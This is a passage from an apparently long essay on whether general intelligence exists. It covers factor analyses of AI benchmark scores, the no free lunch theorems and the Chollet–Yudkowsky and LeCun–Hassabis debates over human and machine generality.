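Researchers can check this for AI models with factor analysis. They take a table of each model's score on each benchmark (a standard test) and work out how few underlying quantities would account for the way the scores vary together. The method comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general factor, g. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, report that g typically accounts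 for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance (the differences between people's scores) in human samples. In their own sample of 591 language models on 12 tests, a general factor accounted for 66 per cent, though they thought the tests might have been too alike, which would inflate the figure.

Later analyses have mostly found a large first factor too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models on ten benchmarks and reports that one factor explains 75 per cent of the variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70 per cent. The number of further factors is much less certain. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors of more comparable size in 29 models on 27 tasks, accounting for 33, 31 and 17 per cent of the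 variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, reports that another group found eight factors in 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The results differ partly because researchers use different rules to decide when a factor is big enough to keep.

Zhu's own analysis uses scores from July 2026 for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. The same model run with more or less reasoning counts as a separate configuration. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the standard test for the number of factors kept only one. When Zhu extracted three, the first accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variance that the benchmarks shared. But release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor, and removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share by 14.9 percentage points. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so some of the apparent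 general ability is progress over time.

Zhu also hid each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Three factors predicted better than one, but only by about 4 per cent of the variance in a benchmark's scores. They did better with the linear methods, which fitted best, and worse with methods based on decision trees. A single number therefore captures most of the pattern in these scores but probably not all of it.

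Krakauer found that the first component, which is closely related to the first factor, explained 90 per cent of the variance for 19 models on five benchmarks. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent for those released from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length arrived. This fall is weak evidence that newer models are becoming more specialised, because the later group has just four models. With four models, the first component always explains at least a third of the variance, even if the abilities are unrelated. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

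Some popular rankings rest on the assumption that ability has a single dimension. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that gives every model one number. Its method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so models that took different tests can be compared. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and uses each model's best result on each benchmark across all settings tested.

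The index summarises abilities well if they rise together. It assumes that a model with a higher number does better on every benchmark, apart from errors in the fit. A model that is excellent at code and poor at writing can get the same number as one with the opposite profile, so the index can't show which of two models is more general. Using the best result from any setting may also make a model look broader than it is in any one setting.

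### A general factor and a single system

Even a perfect general factor would not show that any one model is general. Suppose three models score 90, 60 and 30 on language tests and 9, 6 and 3 on navigation tests. The scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the differences between the models, yet each model scores ten times higher on language than on navigation. The models might be narrow, or the navigation tests might be harder. Factor analysis can't distinguish these explanations, and it normally puts every benchmark on a common scale first, which removes the gap.

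Individuals can be general even when their population has no strong general factor (g). Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people a set of 23 mazes and found no factor that explained more than 12.3 per cent of the variance, but some of the people were still very general on the researchers' measure of generality. The researchers note that g describes a population, and that a population with a strong g could contain a few extreme specialists.

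A general factor does not have to correspond to anything inside a system. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so a battery of sports tests would produce a general factor, even though fitness depends on many separate things such as lung capacity and muscle. A very fit person would still be helpless on the surface of Venus. The factor covers only the tasks in the battery, which people chose because people can do them.

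Several findings suggest that individual AI models do have uneven abilities. Dhar and colleagues found that models with higher scores on ARC puzzles did not always get better ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. In Krakauer's data, scores on a programming benchmark and a hard test of general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04, though this figure may be based on as few as five models. Vinyals's remark about learning from experience suggests another gap.

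The choice of systems also affects the general factor. The large studies cover language models, which developers train on overlapping text and try to improve on many of the same tests. They leave out specialised systems such as Stockfish and AlphaFold. Adding many such systems, each with an excellent score on one test and close to zero on the others, would weaken the correlations between tests and shrink the general factor, even though the language models would be as general as before.

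## The no free lunch argument against general intelligence

Every definition of generality needs a range of tasks and a way of weighting them. If the range includes every logically possible task, weighted equally, then no system does better than any other, or than chance. This is roughly the no free lunch theorem, a family of results about search and learning from the 1990s. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, some have argued that the theorem makes fully general intelligence impossible. Claim A would then be true in an extreme form, because the region of general designs would be empty.

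### The theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the theorem for search problems. A search problem consists of a finite set of points, each with a value. The points might be delivery routes and the values their lengths. An algorithm tries one point at a time, and chooses the next one using only the values it has found so far. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the result in a compact form:

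Σ E(Φ | f, m, a) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, b), summed over every possible problem f.

- f is a problem, meaning one way of giving a value to every point.
- m is the number of different points that the algorithm has tried.
- a and b are any two search algorithms.
- Φ is a score that depends only on the values found, such as the length of the shortest route so far.
- E(Φ | f, m, a) is the score that algorithm a can expect on problem f after m tries.

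The key condition is that the sum gives every problem the same weight. The theorem also ignores running time and counts only new points, so an algorithm loses nothing by revisiting old ones.

If each of three points has a value of 0 or 1, there are 2^3 = 8 possible problems. Suppose an algorithm can try two points to find a 1. The first point is a 1 in four problems. In the other four, whichever point it tries next is a 1 in two. Every algorithm therefore succeeds in six of the eight problems, because finding a 0 at one point gives no information about the others. Wolpert and Macready point out that, for the same reason, an algorithm that looks for the highest point by moving uphill does no better on average than one that moves downhill.

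### Three items and eight labellings

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) traces the version for learning to earlier papers by Wolpert and by Schaffer. In this version, a learner gets the correct labels for some items and must guess the rest. A very small case can show how the proof works.

Suppose there are three emails, and each is either spam (1) or not (0). There are eight ways to label them: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. A rule predicts the third label from the first two. The first two labels can be 00, 01, 10 or 11, and each pair fits two of the eight labellings, one ending in 0 and one ending in 1. Whatever the rule predicts, it is right for one and wrong for the other. Over all four pairs, it is right in four of the eight cases. There are sixteen possible rules, since a rule makes one of two predictions for each pair, and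 all sixteen are right in four cases.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald use a similar case, in which someone guesses on three mornings in a row whether their oatmeal will be tasty. There are 128 possible rules for guessing. Each rule makes no mistakes in one of the eight possible histories, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. So all the rules have the same spread of mistakes as well as the same average.

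Now suppose that the two constant labellings, 000 and 111, count double. The total weight is 10, divided as follows:

| First two labels | Weight if the third is 0 | Weight if the third is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 |

A rule that repeats the first two labels when they agree, and predicts 0 when they don't, is right for 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6 units of weight. The opposite rule is right for the other 4. Of the sixteen rules, four are right for 6 units, eight for 5 and four for 4. When the weights are unequal, some designs can be better than others, so it makes sense to ask how many are.

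Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that choosing equal weights, which may look neutral, amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. With equal weights, the first two labels carry no information about the third. Even after a thousand spam emails in a row, the next email would still have a 50% chance of being spam.

Making some problems more likely than others doesn't always favour one search algorithm over another. Doubling the weight of 000 and 111 helps a rule that guesses labels, but it wouldn't help a search for a 1, because where one looks makes no difference when all the values are the same. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the values of any problem in the set among its points always gives a problem that is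 also in the set. With three points and two values, only 15 of the 255 possible sets meet this condition, and Igel and Toussaint report that such sets are a negligible share in general. They also think that practical problems are unlikely to form such a set. For example, delivery routes that differ by one turn tend to have similar lengths, and shuffling the lengths would destroy that pattern.

### Chollet's argument

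In a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet argued against the idea that an AI could keep improving itself until it left human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky quotes much of the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published. Part of Chollet's case is that general intelligence doesn't exist:

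1. By the no free lunch theorem, no problem-solving algorithm can outperform chance across all possible problems.
2. If intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, we can therefore understand it only in relation to a specific problem.
3. The intelligent systems we know are all highly specialised. AI systems specialise in tasks such as playing Go or sorting images into categories, an octopus in being an octopus, and a human in being human.
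4. There is therefore no such thing as general intelligence.

The first premise is true if all problems are weighted equally, but the second doesn't follow from it. The theorem implies that an algorithm's performance depends on which problems are included and how they are weighted, but the set of included problems can be very broad. Chollet's own later measure of intelligence allows for this, since it defines generality relative to a range of tasks rather than a single task.

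The third premise was a fair description of AI in 2017, but foundation models have made it much less accurate. Whether it holds for humans depends on how one describes the problem they solve. "Being human" can be called one problem, but it isn't a narrow one, because it includes farming, surgery and chess.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Quickies*, a blog post from December 2017, objected to using the theorem. He called it the trivial statement that nothing outperforms brute-force search on random instances of a problem, and wrote that citing it to show the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". His objection depends on the word "random", because most problems people want to solve are not random. Aaronson found some valuable criticism in the essay, and he thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as the near-certainty of the futurist Ray Kurzweil on the other side.

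### Four ways to predict a coin

Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can beat a 50-50 forecast on arbitrary sequences of heads and tails, because giving some sequences a higher probability means giving others a lower one. But he argued that some predictors are more general than others in a world with patterns, and he ranked four of them by generality.

The narrowest forecaster always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. No forecaster can do better if the flips are independent and the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time. But it would still forecast 73 per cent for a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time, however many tails came up.

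Laplace's rule of succession is more general. After M heads and N tails, it sets the probability of heads on the next flip at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

The rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 before any flips and 5/6 after four heads and no tails. After 100 flips, it gives 74/102 (about 72.5 per cent) if 73 were heads and 8/102 (about 7.8 per cent) if 7 were. It comes to predict almost as well as the fixed predictor on the coin that predictor was designed for, and it also works for other coins.

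The rule follows from assuming that the coin has some fixed frequency of heads and that every frequency from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This doesn't make every sequence equally likely. For three flips, HHH and TTT each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six sequences each have a probability of 1/12. Each constant sequence therefore gets three times the weight of any other sequence, compared with twice the weight in the email example.

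A person can also notice the order of the flips. If the flips keep repeating HTT, Laplace's rule converges on a 1/3 chance of heads for every flip, while a person soon becomes almost certain what each flip will be.

The most general of the four is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. It starts with every program that could generate the sequence and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, as in the simplicity weighting of designs. It then drops the programs whose output contradicts the flips so far and predicts from the weights of those that remain. A program that prints HTT forever starts with more weight than one that prints HTT a thousand times and then only tails, because the second needs extra bits to specify the switch. Solomonoff induction can learn any sequence that a short program generates, but no computer can run it.

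Even Solomonoff induction fails to predict some sequences. In one such sequence, every flip is the opposite of the result that the method rates more probable. No program can generate this sequence, because Solomonoff induction would eventually learn to predict any sequence that a program could generate.

Yudkowsky adds that none of these predictors need do much worse than a 50-50 forecast in a world of fair coins. This is true of Laplace's rule, which soon settles near 50 per cent, but less true of the fixed predictor, which stays at 73 per cent. However, the fixed predictor is right about its own coin from the first flip, while Laplace's rule needs a dozen or more flips to get close. Yudkowsky concedes that this matters if a lot depends on the first few flips.

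Yudkowsky uses the Moon to make the same point about people. Natural selection never prepared humans to live there, but they can function there because the Moon is enough like the Earth that learning from experience still works. Electrons have the same charge in both places, for instance. In a universe where the future had no simple relation to the past, people would fail. He therefore claims only that human intelligence covers a much broader range of problems than an octopus's does, not that it is absolutely general.

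Humans are more general than octopuses, even if culture explains much of that generality. Chollet's essay places most human intelligence in culture and tools instead of individual brains, so he could answer that nobody got to the Moon alone. But octopuses have not built a culture that could send them there.

Chollet also doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would learn to control it, or even survive for more than a few days. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky treats this as an open empirical question. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the fixed predictor and never adapt, or it might be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted, which starts by giving heads a 73 per cent chance but still adjusts to new flips. After another 1,000 flips with 70 heads, its forecast would be 13 per cent and still falling. In either case, Yudkowsky expects that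 people could learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a console, just as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes.

### Simple data and simple learners

Yudkowsky's reply relies on the world having patterns that short programs can describe. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues tested this on real data in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) and found that neural networks have a matching bias towards simplicity.

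One version of the no free lunch theorem uses description length. A classifier is a program that predicts labels, and a good one can compress them, because someone who has the classifier needs only a few more bits to correct its mistakes. The description length of the labels is therefore at most the length of the classifier plus the length of the corrections and some small terms. Random labels almost never have a short description, so a short classifier can't predict them well. For a million random yes-or-no labels, a 10,000-bit classifier can save only about 10,000 bits, so it still needs about 0.99 bits per label, compared with 1 bit for tossing a coin.

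Nearly all possible labellings are random in this sense. At most about one in 2^99 has a description at least 100 bits shorter than the labelling itself. If a learner labelled every unseen item correctly in all of these compressible cases, its accuracy on the rest would have to fall below 50 per cent by only about 2^-100 to keep its average over all labellings at 50 per cent.

A generalist can do well on a wide range of structured labellings and badly on random ones, which nobody wants to learn. The usual illustrations of the no free lunch theorem make this easy to miss. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), for example, has a diagram of performance curves with equal areas under them, including one for a general-purpose classifier. Such a diagram can suggest that performance is a fixed quantity, which a specialist concentrates and a generalist has to spread thinly.

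Goldblum and colleagues found that real labels can be compressed. They trained networks on several tabular datasets and two standard image datasets, then compressed the networks. In most cases, the compressed network and the corrections together took up far less space than the raw labels, which would be extremely unlikely if the labels were random.

They also trained networks designed for recognising images on unrelated data, such as records of airline delays and of clicks. They turned each record into an image with one pixel for each column of the table. The networks still predicted well, even though they are built on the assumption that nearby pixels are related, which was false here. An upper bound on their error, calculated from their compressed size and training error, was close to their actual error on new records. This is good evidence that a network designed for one kind of data can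 learn another, though it doesn't show that the network matches the best methods designed for tables.

Language models are also biased towards simple patterns. The researchers generated number sequences from short formulas such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, and measured the probability that GPT-3 assigned to each sequence. The probability fell roughly exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence became more complex, much like the weights in Solomonoff induction. GPT-3 could have learned this bias from its training text. But untrained copies of the earlier model GPT-2, whose parameters were random, also produced simple repeating sequences far more often than irregular ones. At least part of the bias therefore comes from the design of the network, though this result doesn't show which networks training will find.

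A preference of this kind is an inductive bias, an assumption that makes a learner favour some explanations of its data over others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the valid lesson of the theorem is that any learner that works from data alone must have such a bias. They add that many standard methods take a model as well as data, so people can use the same method with different assumptions for different problems.

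Goldblum and colleagues argue that a single system can choose its own assumptions for each new problem, without an expert, by cross-validation, which means testing the candidates on data held back from training and keeping the best. They calculate that even with 100 million candidates and 20,000 held-back examples, the chosen candidate's error on new data would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the calculation limits the gap between the two errors, not how large they are. With random labels, the chosen candidate would be wrong about half the time both in the test and on new data.

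Current networks can't learn every simple pattern, as Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge. A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each input, which rules out many short algorithms that would generalise well. Other researchers had found that transformers failed at some simple problems with patterns nested inside one another.

### Broad success without a guarantee

Wolpert does not believe the theorem describes the real world, and says nobody should read it as advocating equal weights. He objects that showing the weights are unequal does not settle which algorithm to use, because one must also show that the actual weights favour that algorithm. Before Goldblum and colleagues, other researchers had used description length to argue against the theorem. Wolpert answered that they had simply assumed short programs were more likely, and that the theorem allows for this.

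Wolpert illustrates the point with two scientists who have the same favourite learning methods. One uses cross-validation to pick the method that did best on held-back data, while the other picks the one that did worst. By the theorem, the two scientists do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Wolpert finds it hard to imagine anyone choosing the second approach, but he thinks the assumption behind this preference is very hard to express mathematically.

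Goldblum and colleagues have evidence for their assumption, but it comes from data that people have already collected. Applying it to new data depends on the world staying as regular as it has been. Wolpert is right that no theorem guarantees this, but narrow systems have the same problem. A program that finds tumours on scans relies on next year's scans resembling last year's. The lack of a guarantee is therefore no reason to think that narrow intelligence is possible and general intelligence is not.

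The theorem rules out a system that succeeds on every possible problem, or that beats chance on average when all problems count equally. A general system in the sense used here does not have to do either. The theorem does not determine how wide a range of tasks one system can cover in a structured world. LeCun's argument from the number of possible functions is separate, because it concerns how much a finite brain can represent.

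The theorem also doesn't establish how much performance a system loses by being more general. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, calls the theorem uninteresting because a useful intelligence only has to do well in most environments, but then raises the question of whether generalists might face some stronger limit. Suppose the same effort could produce either a mind that scores 10 each for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, or one that scores 100 for social intelligence and 5 for each of the others. If a mind's power is the product of its three scores, the generalist has a power of 1,000 and the specialist 2,500. These numbers are invented, and the theorem can't confirm or refute them because it doesn't take effort into account. Anyone who cites it in favour of specialised AI therefore needs separate evidence of how much performance a system loses by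 covering more of the tasks people want done.

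## The finite capacity argument of LeCun and the reply of Hassabis

LeCun argues that the brain's limited size lets it represent so few of the mathematically possible functions that it makes no sense to call its intelligence general. Hassabis answers that a system is general if, in theory, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Humans and nearly all computers fail LeCun's standard but meet Hassabis's.

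### The exchange of December 2025

LeCun made his claim in *EP20* (2025), a 15 December episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. He said that people's view of themselves as general is "simply an illusion", as quoted by The Decoder. His example was chess, where looking many moves ahead means searching a branching tree of possibilities, and the brain lacks the speed and memory to do this well. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for computers, and the reverse. Computers have been able to do calculus for decades, but robots still can't do what any cat can.

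Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. He granted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from, as the no free lunch theorem implies. But he took generality to mean what a system's architecture could learn given enough time, memory and data. In that sense he called human brains and foundation models "approximate Turing Machines". A suitable Turing machine can run any program a computer can run, as long as its tape never runs out. On chess, Hassabis was impressed that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

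LeCun answered that theoretical power was not enough, and that what matters is how efficiently a system solves problems with limited resources. He thought the brain was very inefficient at most problems, and supported this with a calculation about vision.

### Two very large numbers

The optic nerve carries signals from one eye to the brain along about a million fibres. LeCun simplifies by treating each fibre as either on or off. A vision task is then a yes-or-no question about the pattern of active fibres, such as whether it comes from a picture of a cat. A function here is a list of answers, one for every possible pattern.

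| Fibres | Possible patterns | Possible yes-or-no functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2^1,024, or about 10^308 |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000, or about 10^301,030 | 2^(2^1,000,000) |

Each extra fibre doubles the number of patterns, because every earlier pattern can occur with the new fibre on or off. Each extra pattern in turn doubles the number of functions, because a function can answer yes or no to it, which is why the last column grows so fast.

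The second number is an upper limit on how many functions the brain can represent. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and their strengths change as we learn. LeCun allows 32 bits for the strength of each synapse, which gives a total of 3.2 × 10^15 bits, or 400 terabytes. Those bits can be set in 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different ways. Each setting gives the brain at most one list of answers to the vision task, so the brain can't represent more functions than there are settings.

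The brain's number would have about 963 trillion digits if written out. The number of all functions would have so many digits that the count of them would itself be 301,030 digits long.

LeCun's limit does not count the information in the wiring. It takes about 37 more bits to specify which of roughly 100 billion neurons each synapse leads to, so the total should be about twice as large, but this does not change his conclusion.

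LeCun had been using the first number for years. In *Yann LeCun*, a 2019 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he counted the functions the same way and said that the visual cortex could compute only a tiny fraction of them, but he gave no figure for the brain then. Fridman objected that people can learn in an impressive number of different domains, even if their ability is not arbitrarily general. LeCun replied that people feel general only because they can't imagine tasks beyond their comprehension.

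### What the ratio measures

The arithmetic is correct, but it gives practically the same result for every physical system. The brain's share of all the functions is 2^-(2^1,000,000 − 3.2 × 10^15). Since 2^1,000,000 has 301,030 digits and 3.2 × 10^15 has 16, the subtraction changes only about the last 16 digits. For a machine with a million times as much memory, it changes about the last 22. A thermostat that stores a single bit can represent at most two functions, and its share is practically the same as the brain's.

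To represent even half the functions, a system would need 2^1,000,000 − 1 bits, one fewer than it would need to represent all of them. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. If generality requires representing a large share of these functions, nobody can build a general system, and this standard doesn't distinguish humans from chess engines, because neither is general. The ratio therefore doesn't support claim A in any useful sense.

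Taken by itself, the number of possible states that LeCun estimates for the brain does distinguish it from the thermostat, but that number measures memory. A set of disks holding 400 terabytes has as many possible states, and it can't learn anything by itself.

Another problem is that nearly all the functions in the count are random, like nearly all the labellings in the no free lunch theorem. Even if every atom in the universe stored one bit of a description, there would be fewer than 2^(10^80 + 1) possible descriptions, so almost none of the functions could be described, and nobody could state the rest as tasks.

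LeCun acknowledges this in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, where he says that under any measure of complexity, a tiny number of things are simple and almost everything else is random. He takes this as a reason why no system can be completely general, but it is also a good reason to leave out the random functions when judging whether a person is general.

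If the synapses could hold any program, however, one brain would have room for about three trillion functions that people can describe in 1,000 bits each, so a lack of storage doesn't explain why people fail at simple tasks. They may fail because they can't find the right program from experience, or because they run it too slowly.

For example, someone might have to say whether the number of active fibres is even or odd. The task can be described in one sentence, and a chip that handles a billion fibres a second could do it in a thousandth of a second. A person can't see the answer at a glance, but could count the fibres at one per second and finish in about eleven and a half days. Hassabis could fairly say that people can do this task, though LeCun would have good reason to call them hopeless at it.

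### The scrambled optic nerve

The 2019 interview also contains a better argument. LeCun imagined cutting a person's optic nerve and inserting a device that shuffles the fibres into a random but permanent order. He was certain that the person would never learn to see as well as other people, even if this happened in infancy. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours. Normally this works well, because signals from nearby points in the world reach neighbouring parts of the cortex. After the shuffle, those signals would arrive far apart.

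The shuffle destroys no information. Specifying the new order takes about 18.5 million bits, a tiny fraction of the capacity LeCun grants the brain. If the person failed to learn, the cause would be an inductive bias in the wiring, not a shortage of memory. Unlike the ratio, this claim is about learning and could turn out to be false.

Researchers can shuffle the pixels of the images that they give to a neural network. A fully connected network, in which every input feeds every unit in the next layer, has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so on average it learns equally well from shuffled and ordinary images. It usually does worse on ordinary images than a convolutional network, the type LeCun pioneered, because a convolutional network looks for patterns among neighbouring pixels and ordinary images contain such patterns.

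A false assumption may do less damage than LeCun expects. Goldblum and colleagues trained image networks on tables of data, where that assumption was false, and the networks still predicted well. But those tables were much simpler than human vision, and a cortex may be less flexible than an artificial network.

If LeCun is right about the cortex, human vision is specialised for a world in which nearby points tend to belong to the same object. But people live in such a world, and with vision that relies on this regularity they can still learn to read X-rays, fly aeroplanes and recognise thousands of faces.

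### Running a program and learning one

Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too broad. A laptop is an approximate Turing machine before anyone installs a program on it, and so, very probably, is the processor in the $30 gadget that, as LeCun told Manyika, can beat people at chess. Being able to compute anything in theory therefore doesn't separate general systems from narrow ones either.

Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues do not find it obvious that brains are even approximate Turing machines. They argue that even if brains are, limits on memory, time and attention confine people to a tiny part of all possible problems. A person with enough paper could follow a chess engine's instructions by hand, but if the engine took a billion steps per move, someone working at one step per second would need about 32 years to choose each one.

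Following a program is also different from discovering it. Hassabis included data among the things a learner needs, and the amount can be impossibly large. To learn a function with no pattern, a learner has to see the answer for every combination of inputs. Thirty on-off inputs have about 1.07 billion combinations, which would take 34 years to see at one per second. Sixty inputs would take about 37 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Functions with a pattern need far fewer examples, but only if the learner's assumptions suit the pattern. So the fact that a brain could learn something with unlimited data is very weak evidence about what a child can learn in a year.

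The phrase "anything computable" is too strong even in theory. For any learner that is itself a program and always makes a prediction, a second program can run the learner and print the opposite of each prediction. The result is like the reversed sequence that Solomonoff induction fails to predict, except that this one is computable, so no program can learn to predict every computable sequence.

The sequence is contrived, so Hassabis would lose little by claiming "a very wide range of things" instead of "anything". He would then have to say how wide the range is, and the comparison with a Turing machine doesn't help with that.

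Foundation models also fit the comparison less well than ordinary computers do. LeCun pointed out on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take. Later models partly overcome this limit by writing out their reasoning before they answer. The text serves as a kind of tape, but a model can only process a limited amount of it.

### Carlsen and the blind spots

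Goldfeder and colleagues developed LeCun's position in February 2026. They distinguish two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an educated adult can do many different things, including planning, abstract thinking and delicate manual work. They reply that the same adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven.

The other reason is that people can specialise in anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Here the paper uses the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest chess player ever. It argues that he "is not objectively good at chess" but only good compared with other people, since it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. The paper adds that many animals can do things people can't do well, such as echolocation. It concludes that humans adapt very well, but only within the range of tasks they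 evolved to address, and that they seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

Chess is better evidence than the count of functions, because it has short rules and people care about it. It shows that human performance can fall far below what is possible, but a general system, as defined here, doesn't have to excel at anything. Chess also counts against the paper's conclusion. Natural selection didn't prepare people for chess, yet millions play it competently, so the range of tasks that people can learn must extend well beyond those that mattered for survival. The conclusion may be meant to cover only learning at a high level, but that is a claim about how well people perform rather than how many things they can learn.

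The claim about blind spots is harder to judge. People know that they are bad at chess and can't echolocate, but LeCun suggested in 2019 that they might also have blind spots they don't know about. He used the example of a gas, whose pressure and temperature we can measure, while we treat the unknown motion of its molecules as heat. He thought it very possible that this motion has a strong structure that we are not wired to perceive. It may, but our inability to see the structure is no evidence that it exists. A machine that could predict what looks like noise to us would be better evidence.

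### Speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for a fast-learning system, which they call "superhuman adaptable intelligence". It should be able to learn to exceed humans at human tasks and adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. The proposal is close to Chollet's, except that they reject the word "general" and don't want to use human performance as the benchmark.

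The restriction to useful tasks excludes a potentially infinite set of useless ones. The paper doesn't define usefulness, though it mentions economic value and agreement within society as two options. But nearly all the functions in LeCun's count are useless by any definition. If a future machine doesn't have to learn them, it seems unfair to count them against humans. If the same restriction applies to people, the question is what share of useful tasks they can learn, and the paper gives no estimate.

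The paper measures learning speed instead of listing skills because the list would never end. However, testing speed also requires choosing tasks, and that choice can change which system looks faster. Suppose system A learns any board game in 1 hour but needs 1,000 hours to learn to drive, while system B takes 50 hours to learn anything. On a test of nine board games and driving, A averages about 101 hours and B looks twice as fast. With 99 board games and driving, A averages about 11 hours and looks more than four times as fast as B.

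How fast a system learns also depends on what it already knows. A system that has practised chess for years will seem to learn a slight variant almost at once, which is why Chollet's measure takes prior knowledge and practice into account. The paper faults OpenAI's definition of AGI, systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", because testing whether a system meets it would require an ever-growing set of tasks. The same difficulty arises in checking that a system can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do.

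### Words and predictions

Much of the dispute is about the word "general". LeCun told Manyika that there was "a question of vocabulary" and that he didn't agree with that word. According to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he had earlier told an audience in Paris that AGI was a misnomer, since human intelligence is quite specialised. Yet he told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. Hassabis concedes that every finite system is somewhat specialised. So they agree that no real system can do everything, and that machines can eventually match people.

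*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and denies that this is a single unified capacity. The definition fits most of what both LeCun and Hassabis say. It allows a person to have general intelligence and still lose to a $30 chess gadget. The paper also argues that AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others.

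Goldfeder and colleagues deny that the argument is only about words. They say that a wrong idea of generality obscures how engineers could build such an intelligence, and has led people to define the goal too narrowly, as imitating humans. The worry is reasonable if researchers choose their projects to fit the definition. But a researcher can believe that humans are general and still build a system that predicts how proteins fold, as Hassabis's company did with AlphaFold.

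The two men also disagree about what current systems can do and how soon AGI might arrive. On the podcast, LeCun called people who expect AGI in a year or two "completely delusional". In 2026, The Decoder reported that he had suggested current language models aren't intelligent, because intelligence is demonstrated by solving new problems without prior training. Hassabis said that year that AGI was possible within five years. Changing the vocabulary wouldn't remove this disagreement, but experiments could narrow it by measuring how much practice a model needs on a task unlike those in its training data, and whether learning that task makes it worse at other tasks.

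## The trade-off between breadth and performance

Claim B assumes that a general system can't match a specialist at the specialist's own task. Neither the no free lunch theorem nor the brain's limited capacity establishes this. The effect of breadth on performance depends on how tasks affect each other during training, and direct comparisons between systems can help measure it.

### The premise and the reasons for it

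Kelly treats the trade-off between breadth and performance as a law of engineering. He writes on The Technium that nobody can optimise every dimension of a thing at once, and he sees no evidence that minds are exempt. He accepts that people could build a mind like a Swiss army knife, but expects it to do many things passably and nothing very well. He also compares minds with the machines of the past 200 years, some of which can outrun or outlift a person, though none beats an average person at everything that person does.

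Cranes and lathes have so little in common that combining them into one machine would save almost nothing, but mental skills may overlap much more. For example, someone who has learned to read can use that skill to study both law and medicine.

Goldfeder and colleagues give reasons specific to machine learning. They first argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. This is true, but a system that did a few thousand different tasks would already be general.

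Negative transfer, in which learning one task worsens performance at another, is a better reason. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters a little at a time, in whichever direction reduces its errors. If one task pushes a parameter up and another pushes it down, the network may end up worse at both than networks trained on each task alone. The same can happen if the tasks together need more parameters than the network has. But transfer can also be positive, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure.

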